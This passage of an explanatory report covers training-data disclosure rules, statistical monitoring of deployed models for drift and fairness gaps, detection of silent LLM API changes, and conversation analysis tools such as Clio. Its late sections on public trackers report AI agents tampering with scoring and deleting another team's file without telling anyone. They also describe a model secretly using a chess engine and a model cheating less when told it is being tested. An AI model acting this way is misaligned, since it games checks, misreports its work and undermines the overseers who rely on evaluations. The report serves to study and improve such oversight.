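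where s is the mark for a question, w is its weight, and n is the number of questions that apply. The researchers calculate this separately for transparency and usefulness. Transparency means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness means that readers can get at it and understand it. A score of 95 or more earns an A+, 60 a C+ and 40 a D+.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example from a large developer. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no version or link. It also names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains that website owners can block it. The template requires a list of crawled domains, but OpenAI gives only kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

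The part on crawled websites scored 73 for transparency but only 24 for usefulness, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), a more detailed score sheet for another OpenAI model with the same two scores, helps explain the low usefulness score. The usefulness questions that apply to this part are worth 83 points, and OpenAI received none of the 50 points for an accessible and readable list of domains. It lost another 13 for irrelevant information. The remaining 20 points, or 24 per cent of the total, were for explaining clearly what its crawler does.

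Overall, the GPT-6 Astra summary scored 66 (C+) for transparency and 47 (D+) for usefulness. If its eight sections were weighted equally, its usefulness score would be about 58 (C).

The lab had graded 64 summaries by early December. This selection shows the range:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | 97 | 97 |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 90 | 97 |
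| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | 81 | 85 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | 75 | 73 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 47 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 53 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 58 | 49 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 53 | 48 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 41 |

Small open projects do much better than the largest developers, partly because they often have less to explain. For eight of the first ten summaries in the lab's list, the assessors marked the usefulness of the section on crawled websites "not applicable". One of the eight covers Bria 3.2, an image model that Bria AI trained only on licensed data. That summary scored 95 for usefulness, though the template requires so little detail about licensed data that readers learn hardly anything about the training images.

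But large companies can do better than most have. In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. By December four summaries, including one each from Adobe and NVIDIA, had full marks for usefulness in the part on crawled websites, which suggests they contain a usable list. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored more than 39 in that part.

A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the researchers count optional fields as compulsory. The assessors assume that the facts are right unless the document contradicts itself, so a false but consistent summary could still get a high grade. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested their measure of usefulness with rights holders or regulators.

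In what it calls a preliminary analysis, the lab lists another 46 models that it believes should have a summary but for which it found none, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these models may share a summary with another model, and the lab accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol may not need its own if OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers may also have missed some summaries because they are so hard to find. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office publish all the summaries on one website, which would show whether the researchers missed any.

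### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. The law covers systems released since 2022, and developers must post the documentation again for each substantial update. It does not explicitly require a list of websites. It also sets no penalties of its own, though the state can probably use its unfair competition law against developers that don't comply.

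Readers can compare OpenAI's two disclosures, which give different start dates for data collection. The Californian summary, which covers OpenAI's systems as a group, gives a start date of around 2018, according to Popular AI. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, the collection period for crawled data starts in about March 2013. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as the use of older pages that somebody else had archived, but OpenAI does not give one in the EU summary.

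Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Californian law in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply for now. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend enforcement during the case, so even a ruling in California's favour would leave the constitutional claims undecided.

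### The case for secrecy

xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In a later filing the company added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also says that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to describe how it builds its chatbot, Grok. California replies that the law requires only factual information about a product, which helps consumers choose, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

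Developers can more convincingly claim trade secrecy for how they select and mix data than for the names of their sources. Website owners can already see visits from GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, in their server records. But each owner sees only the visits to their own site, and a ranked list of thousands of sites would be more useful to a competitor.

Such a list could also create a security risk by showing anyone who wants to influence future models, as the Pravda network may, where to plant text. The risk is limited, because an attacker can already guess that developers use popular websites and Common Crawl.

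Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, and a list of domains could give other website owners evidence for similar claims. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. But fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for an exemption, because the EU duty exists partly to help people enforce their rights.

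Trade secrets and security are reasons to limit who sees the details, but a regulator could inspect a full list of datasets in confidence. Vetted researchers could send a developer search terms or image fingerprints and receive the number of matches without seeing the data. Someone would have to check that the search covered all the data the developer had used. The AI Office could hardly do all of this under the present rules, which do not require it to check whether a developer trained on a particular work.

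Confidential access would not inform the public either. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in its court brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that people need more information about AI systems to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

### What a summary is good for

An illustrator might want to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the drawings on her website. She can learn from the summary how to block GPTBot in future. She can also look for her website in Common Crawl, but she cannot tell which version OpenAI used or whether its filters removed her pages. Even a full list of the top 10 per cent of domains would probably leave out a small personal website. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary. She may well be unable to find out without going to court.

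When a developer names and links to its public datasets, as the Swiss AI Initiative does for Apertus, safety researchers can download the data and search it for harmful material themselves. If a charity later finds abuse images in one of those datasets, researchers can identify Apertus as a model that may have learned from those images.

In its training data summary, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so readers can't tell which of these it used for GPT-6 Astra or how much they removed. xAI's summary for Grok had even less on the subject in August, when the AI Accountability Lab found no mention in it of removing child abuse material.

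Still, even a vague summary puts some answers on record. OpenAI states that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to create training data for GPT-6 Astra, that it may have used people's interactions with ChatGPT, and that its crawler is not designed to get around paywalls. If evidence from a leak or lawsuit later contradicts one of these statements, the AI Office can ask OpenAI to explain.

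## Detecting changes in a deployed model

A training data summary describes what went into a model before release. Afterwards, different people may start using the model, the world may change so that the training data no longer reflects it, or the developer may replace the model without telling anyone. An organisation that runs its own model can look for such changes in the model's inputs, decisions and errors, but a customer who can only reach a model through an interface has to infer them from its answers.

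### Kinds of drift

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default. The bank then opens branches in a richer region, so more of its applicants have high incomes. Applicants with a given income and level of debt still default as often as before. This is an input shift, or covariate shift. If X is the details on the application and Y is whether the borrower defaults, then P(X), the mix of applications, has changed, but P(Y | X), the chance of default given those details, has not.

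Suppose instead that interest rates rise sharply. The applications look the same as last year's, but households with the same income and debts default more often because their repayments cost more. P(Y | X) has changed while P(X) has not, which statisticians call concept drift. The right answer for the same application is now different, so a model that was accurate last year makes more mistakes this year.

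Real changes often combine different types of shift. In medical diagnosis, for example, an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), who give this example in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the type of shift matters less than whether it is harmful, meaning that it makes the model's errors noticeably worse.

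People are not good at guessing which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and watched for a 10-point rise in its error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently harm the network's performance, but moving them sideways did, even though a person would find that distortion the easiest to cope with.

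### Why input measures mislead

Many banks look for input shifts with the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort applicants into bands, for example by income, and compare the share in each band with a baseline:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ),

where aᵢ is the current share of applicants in band i, bᵢ is the baseline share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if the shares have not changed. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major shift. After the bank opens its new branches, the calculation might look like this:

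| Income band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 25% | 0.173 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.320 |

The index is well above 0.25, so staff get an alarm, although the model's predictions are as good as before for every kind of applicant. After the rise in interest rates, the shares would match the baseline and the index would be 0 while defaults climbed, because the formula doesn't include whether anyone repaid. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used real mortgage data to simulate different borrowers paying off their loans early, and the index was the same every time.

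Other tests that compare only inputs have the same limitation. They are still useful because the inputs are available immediately, while defaults can take years to appear. An alarm from one of these tests is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the model has become worse.

### Why daily tests give false alarms

Suppose the bank counts the model's actual errors instead, and runs a statistical test every day to see if they have become more common. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of days when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

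1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If a model has not changed, testing it daily at the 5 per cent significance level gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days. A weekly fairness check, like the one the UK's Department for Work and Pensions ran on its benefits model, would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year if staff used the same 5 per cent level. Staff who get regular false alarms learn to ignore them, and an organisation that ignored a real alarm can say that it looked like the false ones.

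If each test reuses some of the earlier data, the tests aren't independent, and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly but still grows. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common check that repeats the test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. The check gave a false alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the check's 60 alarms came before the change.

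The simplest way to limit false alarms across repeated tests is to make each test stricter. If each of thirty tests has a 0.17 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5 per cent. But staff have to decide in advance how many tests to run, and stricter tests take longer to detect a real problem.

### Betting against the model

Sequential tests avoid this by adding up the evidence as it arrives, and staff can look at the result as often as they like. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet. Suppose the bank tolerates an error rate of 10 per cent. An inspector starts with 1 unit of play money and bets that the true rate is higher. Her money doubles after each error and shrinks to 8/9 of its value after each correct answer. If it ever reaches 20 units, she raises the alarm.

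At an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

If 100 inspectors each start this game with one unit and stop if they reach 20, they have 100 units between them at the start. Because the game is fair, their average total stays at 100, so on average no more than five of them can reach 20. Each inspector's chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the game goes on, a result known as Ville's inequality. At error rates below 10 per cent the inspector loses money on average, so a false alarm is even less likely.

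If the error rate rises to 20 per cent, the logarithm of her money grows on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044

per case. She needs ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 70 cases. At a 30 per cent error rate it takes about 24 cases, and five errors in a row at the start would be enough.

The multipliers come from comparing an error rate of 20 per cent with one of 10 per cent. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, and a correct answer is 8/9 as likely. This makes the bet good at detecting a rate of around 20 per cent but poor at detecting smaller increases. At 12 per cent the model is over the limit, but the inspector's money still tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. More advanced tests adjust the size of each bet, using only past results.

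A long quiet period also slows detection. After 1,000 cases at a 10 per cent error rate, the inspector typically has almost nothing left to bet. If the rate then doubled, she would need nearly 900 cases to reach 20, instead of 70. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the monitor starts a new bet at every case and raises the alarm when any bet succeeds. With so many bets, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the method guarantees a minimum average wait before one. With a threshold of 1,000, for example, that wait is at least 1,000 cases, and the monitor would detect a rise to 20 per cent after about 155.

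The 5 per cent limit in the original game is on the chance that the test raises an alarm for a model with an error rate of exactly 10 per cent, not on the chance that a particular alarm is false. If 1,000 banks each used this test on such a model, as many as 50 or so could get an alarm.

### Tests for harmful shifts

In the method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose, staff compare the model's errors in use with its errors on test data from before release. They calculate an upper limit for the old error rate, and a lower limit for the new one that they update with each case. The alarm goes off when

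lower limit of new rate > upper limit of old rate + tolerance.

In one simulation, 1,000 test cases gave a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If a model made errors in 8 per cent of those cases, the upper limit for its original error rate would be 10.5 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points, staff would get an alarm once they could be confident that the error rate after deployment was above 15.5 per cent. The chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a level staff choose at the start.

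A monitor's tolerance lets it ignore harmless shifts. Somebody has to set it by deciding how many extra errors are acceptable, because statistics cannot determine that. If the organisation writes this limit down before monitoring starts, it can't raise the limit after an alarm without others noticing.

If conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so after many good months it can take a while to detect a recent decline. It also needs the correct answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the approach to cases where no correct answers are available, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds predictions from a second model. Both depend on how accurately software can estimate the missing answers,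 and that accuracy may change over time.

Xu tried sequential tests on 1.3 million American mortgages from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The models predicted which borrowers would pay off their loans early, usually by refinancing. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance and a model may underestimate the total, but it may still be right about which loans are the most likely to go. Xu separates these two questions with the equation

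actual log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds,

where log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A general wave of refinancing raises α. If the model's scores become less informative, β falls. To monitor β, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether they were mostly loans with high scores. Staff can correct α with a simple adjustment, but a fall in β means that they need to review the model itself.

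Xu used the data from January 2016 to August 2025 as a final test. The alarm for α first went off in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The main test for β stayed below its threshold of 20 for both models. A more sensitive version that restarts every month signalled a fall in β for the frozen model in April 2018.

Many banks track the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random loan that was repaid early than to one that wasn't. Its monthly changes would have been hard to interpret on an ordinary dashboard. Simulations with β held constant reproduced 70 per cent of the variation for the retrained model (95 per cent interval 48 to 100), so most of it may have come from chance and the changing mix of loans.

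### When the guarantees fail

The bet in the earlier example is fair only if the chance of an error is at most 10 per cent in every case, whatever happened in earlier cases. But errors often cluster. If a factory closes and many of its workers default together, one error makes the next more likely, so the inspector can reach 20 too easily even if the long-run error rate is 10 per cent.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows that a betting test can fail badly on real data if it assumes that the order of the results carries no information. Han and Qu attached such a test to systems that forecast weather, traffic, electricity use and similar data. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data, when the theory would have allowed for about seven. On artificial data that met the assumption, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

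Some of the 135 alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. But the test also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when its inputs came from the complete forecasting system, which was adjusting itself as it ran. The automatic response to the alarms made the forecasts worse. During one unusual weather event, the error was 12 times as large as in the same system without the monitor.

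Han and Qu studied one design, and a bank that checks separate loan decisions may have fewer problems. But their advice applies widely. They recommend running the monitor on data known to be normal and publishing the number of alarms alongside any claim about false alarm rates.

### Monitoring gaps between groups

A model's overall error rate can stay steady while it treats one group worse. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same kind of bet to detect a gap between two groups. At each step, the auditor takes one decision about a person from each group and multiplies her money by

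1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the two decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The stake λ lies between −1 and 1, and she must choose it before she sees the decisions.

Suppose Y₀ is a decision about a younger loan applicant, Y₁ is one about an older applicant, and λ is 0.2. If the bank approves only the younger applicant, the auditor's money is multiplied by 1.2. If it approves only the older one, the money is multiplied by 0.8, and if it treats both alike, the money stays the same. When the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bet is fair and the chance of a false alarm at 20 is again at most 5 per cent.

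Suppose the bank approves 60 per cent of younger applicants and 45 per cent of older ones. If the decisions are independent, 33 per cent of pairs favour the younger applicant and 18 per cent the older one, so the alarm sounds after about 150 pairs. If the gap is half as large, the alarm takes about 590 pairs. Chugg and colleagues show that the time needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so small gaps take a long time to prove, especially for groups with few members.

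With a negative λ, the auditor bets that the bank favours the older group. She doesn't need to know the direction in advance, because the method adjusts λ after each pair. She can also tolerate a gap of up to ε by running two bets, one in each direction, that pay only for differences larger than ε. To keep the same overall limit of 5 per cent, each bet then has to reach 40.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data, and compared it with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. The ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only when their false alarm rate was above 50 per cent. Once corrected for repeated testing, they were slower than the betting test.

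The auditor still has to decide which decisions to compare. One standard requires equal approval rates for all applicants. Another requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, but the bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Monitoring many groups separately requires stricter thresholds. With ten separate bets, each has to reach 200 to keep the overall false alarm limit at 5 per cent. Combining the groups avoids this but can hide a problem that affects only one of them. In Li's experiments on the quality of a language model's answers, separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but a monitor of average quality never did.

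Newer work addresses audits by outsiders. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) combines a tolerated gap with a limit on how many times the auditor can query the model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose each new case based on earlier results and stop whenever they want. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern can therefore follow it up without losing the statistical guarantee.

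### Silent changes to language models

Companies that build products on a language model usually send their requests to another company's computers through an interface called an API. They can't inspect the model, and the provider may change it without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, and nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok ran with altered hidden instructions three times, because of rogue employees or bad updates.

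*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), an early and widely discussed study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to fall from 98 to 2 per cent. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether a number was prime.

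The study also reported that far less of GPT-4's code ran without editing. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the researchers counted as a failure even if the code itself was correct. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime to their test and found that accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent. The model's behaviour had clearly changed, which could break a customer's software, but the first results were poor evidence that the model had become less capable.

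Later methods test only whether a model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by comparing two samples of answers. A tester collects many answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, or from the API at two times. The test then measures how often the answers differ, position by position. If answers from different samples differ more than answers within the same sample, the models are probably not the same.

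The test can also catch dishonest resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One service claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but its answers were statistically different from those of the official models. A reseller that passes may still be cheating, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for the same purpose.

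Model Equality Testing needs many long answers, so it is expensive to run around the clock. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average several requests and calculate

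S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the old and new samples, and n is the number of tokens. To see if S is larger than chance would explain, they shuffle the two samples together many times and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

The method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The team checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At the 5 per cent level, a year of hourly checks (8,760 tests) would produce about 438 false alarms, so hourly monitoring needs a much stricter threshold or a sequential test. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for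 models, provide.

The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's ordinary answers. It uses prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely. A model set to always choose the most likely word should give the same answer every time, but on these prompts tiny variations in the computation make it switch between the two. Even a small change to the model usually widens the gap between the two words' probabilities, so one of them stops appearing.

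The researchers find such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then regularly collect three more from each. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will by chance give three identical answers to a given prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five prompts only about one time in 1,000.

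The team checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service. In a wider search, the team found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of 131 services. Two others hid the start of the model's reasoning, so the method could not work on them.

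These tests detect that a model has changed, but not why or whether it got better or worse. They can also miss changes that affect only some users. A fault that affects 16 per cent of requests would leave most test requests unaffected, and a test of Grok's API would not reveal new instructions used only on X. A dishonest provider could also recognise the unusual one-word prompts and send them to the old model.

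### When the judge changes too

To find out if a new version is worse, a company has to assess its answers. Many companies use another language model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive. But the judge's provider may change that model as well. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter.

Li's solution is a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The judge rescores items from this set at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. Changes to the product cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed. One betting test monitors the product and another monitors the judge.

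When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With stricter scoring instructions, which also made the product look worse, it was right in 110 of 120. The test on the old answers has to set off its alarm before the product alarm goes off, or staff may withdraw a product with nothing wrong with it. When both alarms go off close together, the method treats the judge's scores as unreliable and gives no verdict on the product.

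### Public trackers

Outsiders can publish the results of repeated tests, so customers do not have to rely on what each developer chooses to report. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 tests and reports on 78 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company runs each new release through the tests and publishes every result. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

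One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or acting without permission. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it.

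The differences between models are very large. This selection uses figures from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
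| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in each. The first model would be much worse for a customer whose work resembles the scenario in which it always cheats.

Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its own "ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition making clear that the model had to rely on its own thinking, it used a chess program in none of five games. The first result might show dishonesty or a different reading of an unclear rule.

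The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1 per cent of the time. Rates from different tests are not comparable because the tasks and rules differ. But a tracker that keeps its tests the same can show whether a developer's next model cheats more or less than the last.

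Gray Swan tests models when they come out, so its results may no longer apply if a developer later alters a model. A tracker could use the cheap methods for detecting silent changes to check each model every hour for a few dollars a year, and repeat the expensive safety tests only when it detected a change.

### Models that recognise tests

A tracker can mislead if models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent after the researcher added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57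 to 53 per cent.

The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and its author calls the results very tentative. The line also stated outright that the model was in a test, whereas good tests are designed to hide this. Still, if Fable 5.2 can tell from other clues that it is being tested, its 4.1 per cent cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests may be lower than its rate in real use. A low score alone would then not show whether a model is honest or just good at spotting tests.

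Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying tasks from real work and removing signs of an evaluation. But a more capable model may notice clues that the testers missed. The cheating rate might then fall from one version to the next because the newer model is better at recognizing tests, so even a tracker that keeps its tests the same could show progress that users never see.

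Data from real use is the best check on whether tests accurately measure how often AI agents cheat. A developer could sample the tasks its agents did for customers, measure how often the agents cheated, and compare that rate with the rate in tests of similar work. A much higher rate in real use would suggest that the tests understate cheating. Outside testers usually can't make this comparison themselves, because developers and deployers hold the records.

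## Finding patterns in how AI systems are used

Developers hold records of what people do with their models but can't read them all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages each week. Reading them all at ten seconds a message would take about 1.25 million people working full time.

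Software can read that much, but as with training data, somebody has to decide what the keyword lists and classifiers should look for. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, so nobody can list every misuse, and new features keep adding more of both. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, its staff accepted that they could not foresee every risk. Some misuse is also invisible in any single conversation. For example, one request for search keywords looks harmless, even if a spammer is making the same request from hundreds of accounts.

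One solution is to sort conversations by similarity first and decide afterwards which groups look worrying.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. Extract attributes. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
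2. Group similar conversations. Another model turns each summary into a vector, as Deguchi and colleagues did with words, so that similar summaries lie close together. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. There can be thousands of groups.
3. Describe each group. Claude reads some of the summaries in a group and writes a title and a short description.
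4. Drop small groups. The software discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
5. Check for private details. Claude rates each description for privacy, and the software removes those that fail.

Staff can then browse the descriptions, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. In one example from a public dataset, a user asked for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarised this as a request for a caption about digital marketing and grouped it under social media captions. Replacing "video" with "digital" does no harm here, but a summary can also leave out the detail that made a conversation dangerous.

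Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat the analysis often.

### How far to trust the groups

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94 per cent of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set, which covered harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Clio may therefore be less accurate where safety staff need it most. However, the team thinks the test data caused part of the fall, because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations.

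These tests measured whether Clio could recognise topics, not whether it could judge how a model behaved or how a user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. Claude can also exaggerate, for example by describing mere agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of a group to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends counting with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and using the groups to see what each category contains.

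To test privacy, the team had a model check 5,000 real conversations for private information at each stage. The model found it in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had been right on 98 per cent of a separate set of test examples. This is good evidence about accidental leaks, but nobody in this test was trying to extract information.

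### From harmless requests to a pattern

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Heavy traffic from several other accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Some of this activity varied too much in wording for a search for matching text to find, but Clio could detect it because it compares meanings.

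Similar conversations don't prove coordination, since thousands of students may ask about the same exam question on the same evening. Anthropic says that it does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone, and that authorised staff review suspicious ones first. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so it is hard to know how much time reviewers spend on false alarms.

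The team also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which check conversations one at a time. Claude scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average score in each group with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Because the team treated Claude's scores as correct, the comparison could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

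Grouping conversations is of little use for finding rare events. One person planning an attack does not form a group, so Clio would probably not have helped in a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Developers still need classifiers that check individual conversations, even though these produce many false alarms when the harm is rare.

### Fixed categories at OpenAI

In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues used categories they had written in advance. Software removed personal details from about 1.1 million messages, and a language model assigned each message to one of 24 types of request. No researcher read the messages. Fixed categories make it easy to follow changes over time. The researchers found, for instance, that writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of use in a year.

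But the method cannot find a use that nobody thought to list, and the study was not meant to find misuse. None of the 24 categories is a kind of misuse. The sample leaves out banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of training on their messages, so it would usually miss a banned fraudster or a teenager in distress.

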